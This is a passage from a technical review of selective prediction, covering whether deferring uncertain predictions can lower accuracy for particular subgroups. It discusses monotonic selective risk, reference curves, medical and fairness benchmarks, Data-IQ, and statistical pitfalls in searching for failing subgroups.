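The notation doesn't make clear whether the published noise terms are variances or standard deviations. If they are variances, mean squared error is 0.125 with no deferral, but the error axis in Shah and colleagues' plot reaches only 0.03. The terms are therefore probably standard deviations, which would give the following errors.

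| Coverage | Everyone | Majority | Minority | Either group, using a score based on x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 25% | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

At half coverage, overall error has halved while the minority's error has risen by about a fifth. On this reading, the minority's error returns to about 0.018 as coverage approaches zero, whereas with variances it would keep climbing. The score based on x₁ alone avoids the rise in the minority's error, because noise grows with x₁ in both groups, but overall error at half coverage is then 0.012 instead of 0.009.

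Shah and colleagues use this example to motivate a criterion they call *monotonic selective risk*. Let f be the predictor, g the uncertainty score and D the subgroup. The system keeps cases with g(X) at or below a threshold τ, so a lower τ means more deferral. The subgroup's error is:

- MSE(f, g, τ, d) = E[(Y − f(X))² | g(X) ≤ τ, D = d]

The system satisfies the criterion if, for every subgroup d and any two thresholds τ < τ′:

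- MSE(f, g, τ, d) ≤ MSE(f, g, τ′, d)

Under this criterion, stricter deferral must never increase the error in any subgroup. Replacing squared error with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one gives the accuracy version of the criterion, which group B in the first example violates.

The criterion compares each subgroup only with itself. A system can satisfy it while the gap between subgroups widens, or while one subgroup loses nearly all its coverage. A subgroup also passes if deferral leaves the accuracy of its remaining predictions unchanged.

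### The score separates subgroups but not cases within them

A confidence score may indicate which subgroup a case belongs to without indicating whether the prediction is right. Deferral can then raise average accuracy without raising it in any subgroup, which is a form of Yule's paradox. For example, suppose a model is 90% accurate on a group of 900 people and 60% accurate on a group of 100. It is generally less confident about the second group, but within each group its confidence is unrelated to correctness. A common threshold that keeps predictions for 720 people from the first group and 20 from the second raises average accuracy from 87% to 89%. Accuracy within each group stays the same, but the second group loses four-fifths of its predictions.

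Under random deferral, each group's expected accuracy would stay at its starting level. Comparing the average curve with random deferral would not reveal a subgroup's decline, because the average does rise.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong, 2026) shows a partial version of this effect. It tested confidence scores on 3,730 questions in four sets involving audio, images or both. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on the hardest set to over 80% on the easiest. MiniCPM-o 4.5's estimates of the probability that its own answers were right separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.698 on all the questions together, but the AUROC averaged only 0.656 when calculated separately for each set.

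The figures differ because the pooled one compares correct answers from easy sets with wrong answers from hard ones. A score does well on those comparisons just by being higher on easy sets. Here the score also separated correct answers from wrong ones somewhat within the sets, since 0.656 is above chance.

In the same study, Ghinassi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answer each question six times and used the share of answers that agreed as another score. This score had a pooled AUROC of 0.60, but on the audio questions, greater agreement went with lower accuracy. The same score worked on audio questions with MiniCPM-o's answers, so the reversal depended on the model that produced the answers as well as the type of question.

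### The features cannot predict the outcome

The fourth mechanism also gives a flat curve, but a better score would not help. Suppose an outcome has two possible values, and let η(x) be the probability of the first value for someone with features x. The best possible prediction is right with probability max(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Rabanser and Papernot define Bayes noise as the average probability that this prediction is wrong, 1 − max(η(x), 1 − η(x)), over the cases the system keeps.

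Noise flattens a subgroup's accuracy curve only if it is about equally large for everyone in the subgroup. If the best prediction has a 70% chance of being right for every member, retained accuracy is 70% at every coverage, however the members are ranked. If the chance is instead 90% for half of the members and 50% for the other half, average accuracy is still 70%, but a good score can raise retained accuracy to 90% by deferring the second half.

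The two causes of a flat curve call for different responses. An analyst can try to distinguish them by training a second model, using only the subgroup's cases, to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model beats chance on new cases, the original score is missing information that the features contain. If it does not, the outcome may be unpredictable from those features, but the subgroup may also be too small for the second model to learn from. Even when the outcome is unpredictable from the current features, a further test or a better scan could make some cases predictable.

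### A widening gap does not identify the cause

Some studies track the difference in performance between subgroups instead of each subgroup's own curve. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) interprets a gap that widens as more predictions are deferred as a sign that the model is too confident in its wrong predictions for one subgroup. The gap can also widen because one subgroup improves while another stays flat because its outcomes are unpredictable.

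The accuracy gap between two subgroups can widen even when both improve. If their margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and 0.25, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96% in the first group and from 60% to 68% in the second. The gap grows from 24 to 27 percentage points.

The same ambiguity affects *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021), which studied a model that rates breast density. Performance differences between racial groups tended to grow as the model rejected more uncertain cases, even as overall performance improved. This trend is compatible with any of the four mechanisms and does not establish that any group got worse. The study measured performance with kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is not a simple average over cases, so the mixture formula does not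 apply to it exactly. Accuracy and coverage curves for each racial group would show whether any group lost accuracy and how many of each group's cases the model rejected.

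## What have experiments on named subgroups found?

Experiments have found that as a system defers more predictions, accuracy falls for some subgroups, rises more slowly than average for others, and rises as much as for other groups in some cases. The clearest falls come from datasets that researchers chose because they contain a misleading cue that models tend to rely on. Many of these falls are also in subgroups whose membership depends on the correct answer, such as patients who have a disease, so a system cannot identify the members before making a prediction.

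### Five datasets with a misleading cue

Jones and colleagues, whose theory of margins was discussed earlier, also ran the original experiments. They used five datasets in which a feature the model should ignore usually occurs with one label. In each dataset, they formed a subgroup for every combination of correct label and value of that feature, which gave six subgroups in MultiNLI and four in each of the others. The models had no access to subgroup membership.

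| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Usual weakest subgroup | Its accuracy as the model defers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos of celebrities) | Is the hair blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird? | Background | Water birds on land | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lungs? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Fluid but no device | Rises, then falls |
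| CivilComments (online comments) | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with a negation word | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose in all five datasets. On CelebA, the model was right about fewer than half of the blond men before deferring any cases, and the more confident it was about one of them, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, when the model deferred half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the weakest subgroup and from 77% to 95% in the next-weakest.

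These results used the top class probability as the confidence score. Jones and colleagues repeated the test with another standard score, Monte Carlo dropout, using ten predictions for each case. The pattern was the same and slightly worse overall, with a larger drop on Waterbirds and much smaller gains on CheXpert-device.

The CelebA result is the strongest of the five because the decline continues across the range of coverage. The mixed curves are harder to interpret. Except in MultiNLI, the weakest subgroup is also the smallest, making up 0.9% to 4.9% of the training examples. Waterbirds had only 56 training pictures of water birds on land. Jones and colleagues warn that their estimates are noisy at low coverage.

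Wrong labels can also produce a late drop in accuracy. When Jones and colleagues retrained the MultiNLI model to make accuracy more equal across subgroups, two subgroups still lost accuracy at about 20% average coverage. They read the 20 examples from those two subgroups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled.

### Two reference curves

Subgroups start at different accuracies, so it is not obvious how fast each one should improve. Jones and colleagues address this with a *group-agnostic reference*. At each threshold, the reference keeps as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real system does. It picks the correct ones at random from all the model's correct predictions and the wrong ones at random from all its wrong predictions, ignoring subgroups. Its average accuracy curve is therefore identical to the real system's, and only the subgroup curves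 can differ.

Let r be the share of all correct predictions that the system keeps, and s the share of all wrong ones. For a subgroup with accuracy A before deferral:

- reference accuracy = r × A / (r × A + s × (1 − A))

In the earlier example with groups A and B, the system kept 623 of 878 correct predictions (71%) and 27 of 122 wrong ones (22%). Group B started with 80 correct predictions and 20 wrong ones. At those rates, the reference would keep about 57 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones, giving an accuracy of 93%. The real system's accuracy for group B was 70%.

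The *Robin Hood reference* keeps the same totals but favours the weakest subgroup as much as possible. It drops each wrong prediction from the subgroup that is currently least accurate and each correct prediction from the one that is most accurate. In the example, both groups would end up at about 96% accuracy. Neither reference can be used in practice, because both require the correct labels.

In all five datasets, accuracy in the weakest subgroup was well below the group-agnostic reference, which was itself far below the Robin Hood reference. This was true even in MultiNLI, where the weakest subgroup's accuracy rose. The group-agnostic reference multiplies every subgroup's odds of being right (correct predictions per wrong one) by the same factor. In the next-weakest MultiNLI subgroup, the odds rose from about 3.3 to 19. Multiplying the weakest subgroup's odds by the same factor would have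 raised its accuracy from 65% to 91%, but it rose only to 75%.

Jones and colleagues also prove that a weak subgroup has difficulty keeping up with the reference. To keep up when both the subgroup and everyone else start above 50% accuracy, the subgroup must have a higher proportion of cases with near-zero confidence, by at least the ratio of the two error rates. For example, if the model is wrong on 30% of the subgroup and 10% of everyone else, these cases must be at least three times as common in the subgroup. Deferral starts with them, so a subgroup with many errors must have many cases deferred early. For log-concave margins that differ only in position and width, the weak subgroup's margins must therefore be less spread out than everyone else's, but on Waterbirds they were more spread out.

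Sahoo and colleagues applied the same reference to their image-and-text networks on Waterbirds. In five of six combinations of network and class descriptions, the worst group's error rate exceeded the reference by more than sampling noise would explain. With species names and OpenAI's CLIP, for example, it was 28.1% at a target coverage of 80%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. Accuracy in that group still rose with deferral in this setting. A shortfall against the reference is a weaker finding than a violation, because it means only that deferral helps a subgroup less than it helps others.

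### When the subgroup depends on the correct answer

Patients in the weakest CheXpert-device subgroup have fluid around the lungs but no device. The model is right about them only when it predicts fluid, so its accuracy in the subgroup is its *sensitivity* (the share of ill patients it detects) among people without a device. A doctor can see that a patient has no device but doesn't yet know whether the patient has fluid, and so can't tell whether the patient belongs to the subgroup.

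If a score is calibrated for patients without a device, deferring uncertain predictions cannot lower accuracy for that group as a whole, but it can lower accuracy for the ill patients within it.

| Predicted chance of fluid | Prediction | Confidence | Patients | Patients with fluid | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No fluid | 98% | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| 40% | No fluid | 60% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
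| 60% | Fluid | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

With no deferral, the model is right about 904 patients (90.4%) and detects 60 of the 116 who have fluid (52%). If the system defers the 200 less certain cases, accuracy on the rest rises to 98%. But the model confidently predicts "no fluid" for all 16 remaining patients who have it, so accuracy in their subgroup falls to zero.

Fluid is uncommon in this example, so the model is very confident only when it predicts that fluid is absent. The example involves no misleading cue. A fall in accuracy for a subgroup defined by the label is therefore not enough to show that the confidence score is faulty, although the model still misses patients who have fluid. Such a fall is also harder to fix, because a hospital cannot set a separate threshold for people it has not yet diagnosed.

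Both effects could contribute to the results of Jones and colleagues. Comparing subgroups with the same label, such as blond men and blond women, would help isolate the effect of the cue.

In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) used census data to predict whether a person had a high or low income. One method deferred the least confident predictions and aimed to keep 80% of them. With a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), accuracy rose from 78% to 83%, and the share of high earners correctly identified rose from 57% to 62%. But the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have low incomes fell only for white men. It rose for the other combinations of race and sex, and the difference between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points.

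A neural network and a third type of model followed the same pattern. The comparison holds the label fixed, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of a faulty score from that of the arithmetic in the table. If high incomes are less common in some groups, sensitivity could fall there even with a calibrated score.

Other studies found no such fall. Two medical-imaging papers from 2026 report higher sensitivity after deferral:

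- In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 93.2% with 10% of cases deferred and to 95.1% with 20% deferred. Sensitivity also increased at both rates for all three skin cancers, including melanoma.
- In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, sensitivity to abnormalities in gastrointestinal images rose from 46% at full coverage to 61% at 25% coverage, under a change in image resolution. Specificity, the share of normal images classified correctly, rose from 85% to 99%.

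The endoscopy result also shows that sensitivity can start below one half and still improve. But these figures cover only a few deferral rates, so accuracy could dip between them.

On tabular data, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) likewise found that a method with abstention missed fewer positive cases than an ordinary random forest in both demographic groups, though the improvement was sometimes larger for one group. This compares two different methods, so it is weaker evidence about deferral alone.

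### Sex, race and age

Some subgroups are easier to act on because their members can be identified in advance. Shah and colleagues examined such subgroups in insurance data, using a model that predicted patients' annual medical expenses from characteristics such as age, body mass index and number of children. The uncertainty score was the estimated variance of those expenses. As coverage decreased, mean squared error fell for women, who were the majority, but rose for men.

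By the marginal rule, the men whom the system deferred must have had smaller squared errors, on average, than those it kept. Membership in the subgroup does not depend on the outcome, so the arithmetic of rare labels cannot explain this result. However, squared error weights large errors heavily, so a few men with unexpectedly high bills could account for much of the curve's shape. Shah and colleagues also chose the dataset to illustrate the problem, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

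The choice of uncertainty score can determine whether gaps between subgroups grow. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* used about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinical sites to compare four scores. A network rated breast density on a four-level scale, and each score was based on 100 Monte Carlo dropout predictions per image. The table shows the average difference in kappa (chance-corrected agreement) between pairs of subgroups.

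| Uncertainty score | Gap between races, with 1%, 10% and 25% excluded | Gap between scanner types, with 1%, 10% and 25% excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One minus top class probability | 0.041, 0.051, 0.059 | 0.064, 0.073, 0.082 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.040, 0.040, 0.056 | 0.063, 0.062, 0.071 |
| Overlap between the two most likely classes | 0.038, 0.048, 0.062 | 0.061, 0.070, 0.078 |
| Variance across predictions | 0.037, 0.034, 0.047 | 0.061, 0.050, 0.040 |

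Overall performance was similar with all four scores. But as exclusion rose from 1% to 25%, the gap between scanner types shrank by about a third with variance and grew by more than a quarter with top class probability.

The racial gaps are less certain. The two smallest racial groups make up 1.8% and 0.7% of the data, which suggests only about 140 and 55 patients in the test set. Noise also inflates an average of absolute differences, increasingly so as cases are removed. Excluding a quarter of cases raises standard errors by about 15%, which is too little to explain the increase in the gaps with top class probability but could explain much of the increase with variance.

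No confidence score is reliably the fairest. On Waterbirds, Sahoo and colleagues found that ranking images by a network's largest raw output, instead of by the gap between its two largest, removed the worst group's shortfall against the reference. On NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the same change increased the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points at 80% target coverage.

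*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* tested a network that sorted about 25,000 images of skin lesions into eight classes. With ordinary training, accuracy rose with deferral both for patients under 60 and for those 60 or over, and the gap between them narrowed. Results by sex were similar. When the training data were balanced by age, accuracy did fall with deferral for one age group within a rare class, dermatofibroma, but membership in that subgroup again depends on the correct label.

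For language models, much of the concern about named subgroups is about coverage. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* measures how many questions seven models can answer in each African language without exceeding their error rate in English. It also cites research in which the same threshold, applied to every language, accepted English requests more often than others. Speakers of other languages then get fewer answers, even if those answers are no less accurate.

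### Intensive-care patients

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reported widespread failures of deferral in models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. Of the five models tested, one used health records, one used chest X-rays, and three combined the two. The data came from MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, two public collections from one American hospital, with 7,841 training examples.

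The models deferred predictions with high entropy. The table compares performance without deferral to mean performance across a range of deferral thresholds, both averaged over the 25 conditions. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precise a model's positive predictions are at different levels of sensitivity.

| Model | AUROC without deferral | AUROC over the sweep | AUPRC without deferral | AUPRC over the sweep |
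|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| MedFuse (both) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 |
| DrFuse (both) | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.418 | 0.352 |
| MeTra (both) | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.399 | 0.333 |

Measured by AUROC, all five models did worse on average than random deferral, but the results varied widely by condition. With MedFuse, the most accurate of the five without deferral, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.872 for respiratory failure but fell from 0.856 to 0.560 for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke.

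Over the sweep, MedFuse's AUROC rose for 10 conditions and fell for 15, and this split closely matched how common the conditions were. AUROC rose for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of training patients. It fell for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The exception was conduction disorders of the heart, for which it rose by only 0.002.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the losses to miscalibration that differs by class. They calculated calibration error separately for patients with and without each condition. For MedFuse, the error averaged 49 percentage points among patients with a condition and 9 among those without it, but only 2 for all patients together. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger error among affected patients tended to have worse results under deferral.

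But separating patients by their true label produces large calibration errors even if a model is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose 6.3% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a 6.3% chance of having it. It always predicts "no" with 93.7% confidence, and it is right for 93.7% of patients. But it is wrong for every patient who has the disease, so the calibration error for that class is 93.7 percentage points, while the error for the other patients is 6.3 points because it is always right about them.

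One of the 25 conditions, a category of upper respiratory disease, affected 6.3% of training patients. MedFuse's class-level errors for it were 92.1 points among patients with the disease and 5.5 among those without, while its ordinary calibration error was 0.7. A calibrated model with almost no useful information would produce similar figures. They show that the model rarely detects the disease, but they are weak evidence that its probabilities are wrong. Rarity could also explain why class-level errors correlate with poor results under deferral.

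Whether performance improves can also depend on the metric. AUROC can fall while accuracy rises if a system defers most of the positive cases, as in the data on borrowers in financial distress. AUPRC is even more sensitive to this, because its value for a random ranking equals the share of positive cases, which shrinks as the system defers them. This probably explains part of the fall in MedFuse's AUPRC for acute cerebrovascular disease from 0.432 to 0.075.

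Extreme thresholds contributed to the losses, but Lechuga López and colleagues also saw AUROC and AUPRC stagnate or decline at intermediate thresholds. Their results are good evidence that these models rank patients poorly among the cases they keep, especially for rare conditions, but they don't establish that accuracy on those cases fell for any condition.

### How often does accuracy fall?

As more predictions were deferred, accuracy in the weakest subgroup fell throughout in one of Jones and colleagues' five datasets, rose and fell in three, and rose slowly in one. These results don't show how often deferral fails in general, because Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which earlier work had already found that models rely on misleading cues. They also selected the training X-rays for CheXpert-device so that whether a device was present matched whether fluid was present in 90% of cases,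 and Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

Researchers sometimes choose the subgroups for a similar reason. In a test on brain scans, *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* first divided patients by imaging centre and found no difference in performance, then divided them by tumour size, where a difference was already well known. This is a sensible way to study how a failure works, but it makes failures look more common than they are. Selection can also make failures look rarer, since researchers who propose a new method have a reason to report the settings where deferral helps.

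Some seemingly relevant results measure something other than accuracy within each subgroup. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty and fairness methods, found that abstention lowered overall error but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. A system can become more accurate for every group without reducing that imbalance.

Sahoo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, testing the same three networks on Waterbirds and NICO++. On Waterbirds, the worst group usually fell clearly short of the group-agnostic reference. On NICO++, whose photographs do not deliberately pair objects with backgrounds, they found no clear shortfall in the worst context with either of the two main scores. This fits the view that strong misleading cues cause much of the shortfall. But the Waterbirds subgroups are defined by both background and correct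 label, while the NICO++ subgroups are defined by context alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the subgroup definitions.

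## What if the failing subgroup has no name and must be found in the data?

Researchers can check a subgroup such as men or older patients only if they have recorded the characteristic and thought to examine it. But deferral may fail for a group defined by a combination of features that nobody has listed, such as patients of a certain age with a particular cancer stage and treatment. Researchers must search the data to find such a group, and the search can produce a curve that looks like a failure even when there is none.

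### How Data-IQ sorts cases

*Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) groups cases by how a model learns them. The method is designed for tabular data such as hospital records, where patients with similar features can have different outcomes. It works with any model that learns in stages, including neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add one small decision tree at a time.

1. Save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at each of E stages of training.
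2. For each training case, record pₑ, the probability that checkpoint e gives to the correct label.
3. Average these probabilities: mean p = (1/E) × Σ pₑ.
4. Calculate the case's data uncertainty: (1/E) × Σ pₑ(1 − pₑ).
5. Label the case *Easy* if its mean p is at least 0.75 and its data uncertainty is below the training set's median. Label it *Hard* if its mean p is at most 0.25 and its data uncertainty is below the median. Label every other case *Ambiguous*.

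p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows three invented patients and four checkpoints, with a median data uncertainty of 0.15.

| Probability given to the correct label | Mean | Data uncertainty | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.10 | Easy |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
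| 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 | Hard |

An earlier method, Data Maps, rates cases as more ambiguous the more their predicted probability varies between checkpoints. It would rank the second patient as the least ambiguous of the three, because the model is equally uncertain about that patient throughout training. Seedat and colleagues avoid this problem by using data uncertainty instead.

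In the medical datasets, Easy cases were mostly severely ill patients who died and less ill patients who survived. Hard cases were mostly severely ill patients who survived and less ill patients who died. Ambiguous cases were patients with similar features but different outcomes.

The published rule makes at least half of the training cases Ambiguous, because no more than half can have data uncertainty below the median. Accuracy figures from another experiment in the paper imply an Ambiguous share of 50% to 52% in all four datasets. However, the paper also reports a synthetic dataset in which 70% of cases are Easy. This rule cannot produce that share, so some experiments must have used a different cut-off.

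A new patient has no known outcome, so step 2 is impossible. Seedat and colleagues instead use UMAP, which places cases with similar features close together on a simplified map, to find the new patient's nearest neighbour among the training cases. If that neighbour is Ambiguous, they treat the new patient as Ambiguous too. A hospital could therefore identify Ambiguous patients before knowing their outcomes. The method cannot separate Easy from Hard patients, because Hard cases are scattered among Easy ones with similar features.

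### The deferral test

Seedat and colleagues trained a five-layer Bayesian neural network and ranked cases by its uncertainty. They kept the least uncertain 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%, and each time calculated accuracy on all the cases kept and on the Ambiguous ones alone. Deferring more cases steadily raised overall accuracy, as expected, but lowered accuracy on the Ambiguous cases. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates were less informative about accuracy in that group.

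The paper presents this result as one specific example. Neither the main text nor the appendix names the dataset, gives the number of Ambiguous cases, shows error bars or explains how the test cases were assigned to groups. The appendix describes the network and extends several of the paper's other experiments to more datasets, but not this one.

The overall curve is weak evidence that the score ranks Ambiguous cases well. On the prostate cancer data, a baseline model was right on 74.0% of Ambiguous cases and 93.5% of the others. Deferring every Ambiguous case could therefore raise average accuracy from 83.7% to 93.5%, even if the score only separated the two groups and did not rank cases within them.

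Unpredictable outcomes would not explain the reversal either, because they would leave the Ambiguous group's curve flat, whereas it falls as more predictions are deferred.

### A narrow range of uncertainty

Selecting ambiguous cases excludes those on which a model is most confident, and these confident cases contribute much of the gain from deferral. If a two-class model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and doesn't change during training, the Ambiguous cases are those with confidence up to 0.75.

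| Cases | Confidence | Accuracy with no deferral | Accuracy at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 to 1 | 75% | 97.5% |
| Ambiguous half | 0.5 to 0.75 | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| An even narrower group | 0.5 to 0.6 | 55% | 59.5% |

Deferral improves accuracy in every row, but the gain shrinks from 22.5 points to 11.3 and then to 4.5. Noise can easily hide a gain that small. With 200 test cases in the narrowest group, measured accuracy would be lower at 10% coverage than at full coverage about a third of the time. With 200 cases in the Ambiguous half, this would happen about 12% of the time.

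If one model sorts the cases and another supplies the deferral score, Ambiguous cases could still have a wide range of scores. But if the sorting model's probabilities are close to the truth, the other model's high confidence on some of these cases is mostly error, so the curve is again flat. A narrow range can therefore explain why accuracy doesn't improve, or why it appears to fall in a small sample, but it can't explain a real fall.

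### Groups built from the correct answers

Selecting cases by their correct labels can cause a real fall in accuracy even with a calibrated score, as in the earlier example of patients with fluid around the lungs. Data-IQ's Easy and Hard groups are extreme examples, since the model tends to be right on nearly all Easy cases and wrong on nearly all Hard ones.

Whether changing a case's correct label can affect its membership in the Ambiguous group depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the change turns p into 1 − p. This swaps Easy and Hard but leaves p(1 − p) unchanged, so an Ambiguous case stays Ambiguous. Membership in the Ambiguous group then does not depend on whether the model was right, except through the label's influence on training.

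With three classes, it can. Suppose a calibrated model gives the same probabilities at every checkpoint, and the median data uncertainty is 0.2.

| Probabilities for the three classes | Correct class | Cases | Data uncertainty | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | First | 140 | 0.21 | Ambiguous |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | Second | 60 | 0.21 | Ambiguous |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | First | 100 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
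| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Second or third | 100 | 0.19 | Hard |

The model always predicts the first class. If the system defers the 200 less confident of the 400 cases, overall accuracy on the rest rises from 60% to 70%, but accuracy in the Ambiguous group falls from 80% to 70%. This happens because the rule has moved every less confident error into the Hard group, so deferral removes only correct predictions from the Ambiguous group.

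Seedat and colleagues reported the same pattern, although here the score is not faulty. Only one of their four datasets has three classes. It contains fetal heart recordings that doctors rated as normal, suspect or pathologic. If the deferral test used that dataset and grouped the test cases by their correct labels, selection alone could have produced the result. If it used one of the two-class datasets, or assigned test cases to groups by nearest neighbour, a faulty score and chance are more likely explanations.

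### A control for both effects

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they test a prediction model on new patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated a population in which patients differed less from one another but the link between features and outcome stayed the same. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the model was as valid as before.

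To separate the two causes, they simulate outcomes for the new patients from the model's probabilities, at least 100 times per patient, and calculate AUROC on the simulated outcomes. This gives the AUROC to expect if the probabilities are correct. In the less varied population, the expected AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, so the narrower range explained the drop. In a more varied population with a weaker link between features and outcome, AUROC stayed at 0.92 but the expected value was 0.96, so the wider range had hidden that the model no longer fitted.

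An analyst could adapt this control to deferral:

1. Draw a random label for every test case from the deferral model's probabilities.
2. If the grouping rule uses labels, sort the cases again with the drawn labels.
3. Calculate the subgroup's accuracy-coverage curve.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and compare the actual curve with the spread of simulated ones.

In the three-class example, the simulated curves would also fall from about 80% to 70%, so the fall would not be evidence of a fault in the score. For a narrow two-class group, the simulated curves would rise slightly on average but vary widely. If the actual curve falls well outside the simulated spread, the probabilities are wrong for that subgroup. The analyst should then check whether the curve rises or falls, as well as how high it is, because overconfidence alone does not change the ranking.

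The control assumes that the probabilities are calibrated for the whole population, so the analyst may first have to recalibrate them on other data. The analyst also needs to convert any score that is not a probability, such as entropy, into one. Seedat and colleagues did not report such a control.

### Other ways to search

Data-IQ's groups can be hard to describe, and Seedat and colleagues note that it does not show which features put a case in its group. *Subgroup discovery* looks for groups with a short description, such as smokers aged 30 or over. In *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for such groups where a model is unusually certain or uncertain. They measure uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. A larger set means more uncertainty.

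The tools SliceFinder and SliceLine look for combinations of features with high error rates, while Domino and Spotlight look for clusters of errors in a model's internal representation of the data.

High error and high uncertainty don't reliably indicate a monotonicity violation, since a subgroup with many errors can still gain a lot from deferral. SCaPE, an earlier method that Du and colleagues describe, is a closer fit because it searches for groups where a two-class model's scores agree unusually well or badly with the correct labels. An analyst could look for violations directly by ranking candidate groups on how much their accuracy drops as coverage falls between two levels chosen in advance.

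### Why a search finds failures that are not there

Suppose an analyst measures the change in accuracy between two coverages for 100 separate subgroups, where the true change is zero in all of them and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The largest measured drop will be about 7.5 points on average, but the expected drop for that same subgroup in new data is zero.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) observed this kind of shrinkage in a language model's errors. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 long-document questions from the LongBench v2 benchmark and compared error rates for questions with and without each of 34 properties. In the part of the data used for discovery, the error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of the properties.

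They then created *decoys* by shuffling each property's yes-or-no labels among the questions, which shows how large a difference chance can produce. Only one of the 20 properties stood out from the decoys. Its difference was 36 points in the discovery data but 5 points in separate holdout data, below the 10-point minimum they had set. On the same benchmark, where the model was wrong on about half of all questions, SliceLine found a combination of properties with a 93% error rate, but this is only a candidate for a failing subgroup.

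Small subgroups make the problem worse. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict 16 diseases, the largest gaps were between groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and insurance. These combinations divided patients into 8 to 14 groups, the smallest of which had 30 to 45 patients. The audit's planned significance tests covered only single characteristics, so the largest gaps had no p-values. These gaps may be large partly because there were many groups. If ten equally large groups have the same true accuracy, the highest and lowest measurements will differ by about three standard errors on average, compared with about one for two groups.

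### Rankings that do not repeat

Rankings of subgroups can be unstable even when the subgroups are named in advance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examined 158 such subgroups of intensive-care patients. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models with similar overall performance make different predictions for the same people. For each subgroup, the study calculated the gap in AUROC between two models that predict death in hospital, a random forest and a logistic regression.

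The subgroup rankings in the validation and test data barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.032. Noise may not be the only reason, because the two rankings used different measures. The validation ranking used the AUROC gap alone, while the test ranking combined the gap with the subgroup's death rate, so they could disagree even with unlimited data.

Other results from the study are clearer evidence that the data were too thin:

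- Only 57 of the 156 subgroups for which Adu Bonsu could calculate a required sample size were large enough. None of the subgroups defined by three characteristics were.
- The subgroup with the highest score, heart patients aged 80 or over, had 581 members and was too small for a firm conclusion.
- In simulations with 25 patients and no true gap, the method still detected one 60.6% of the time.

No subgroup met all of the study's criteria for high priority. These figures concern disagreement between models rather than deferral, but a subgroup's accuracy-coverage curve is at least as hard to estimate because it rests on fewer cases at each step.

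### Separate data for discovery and confirmation

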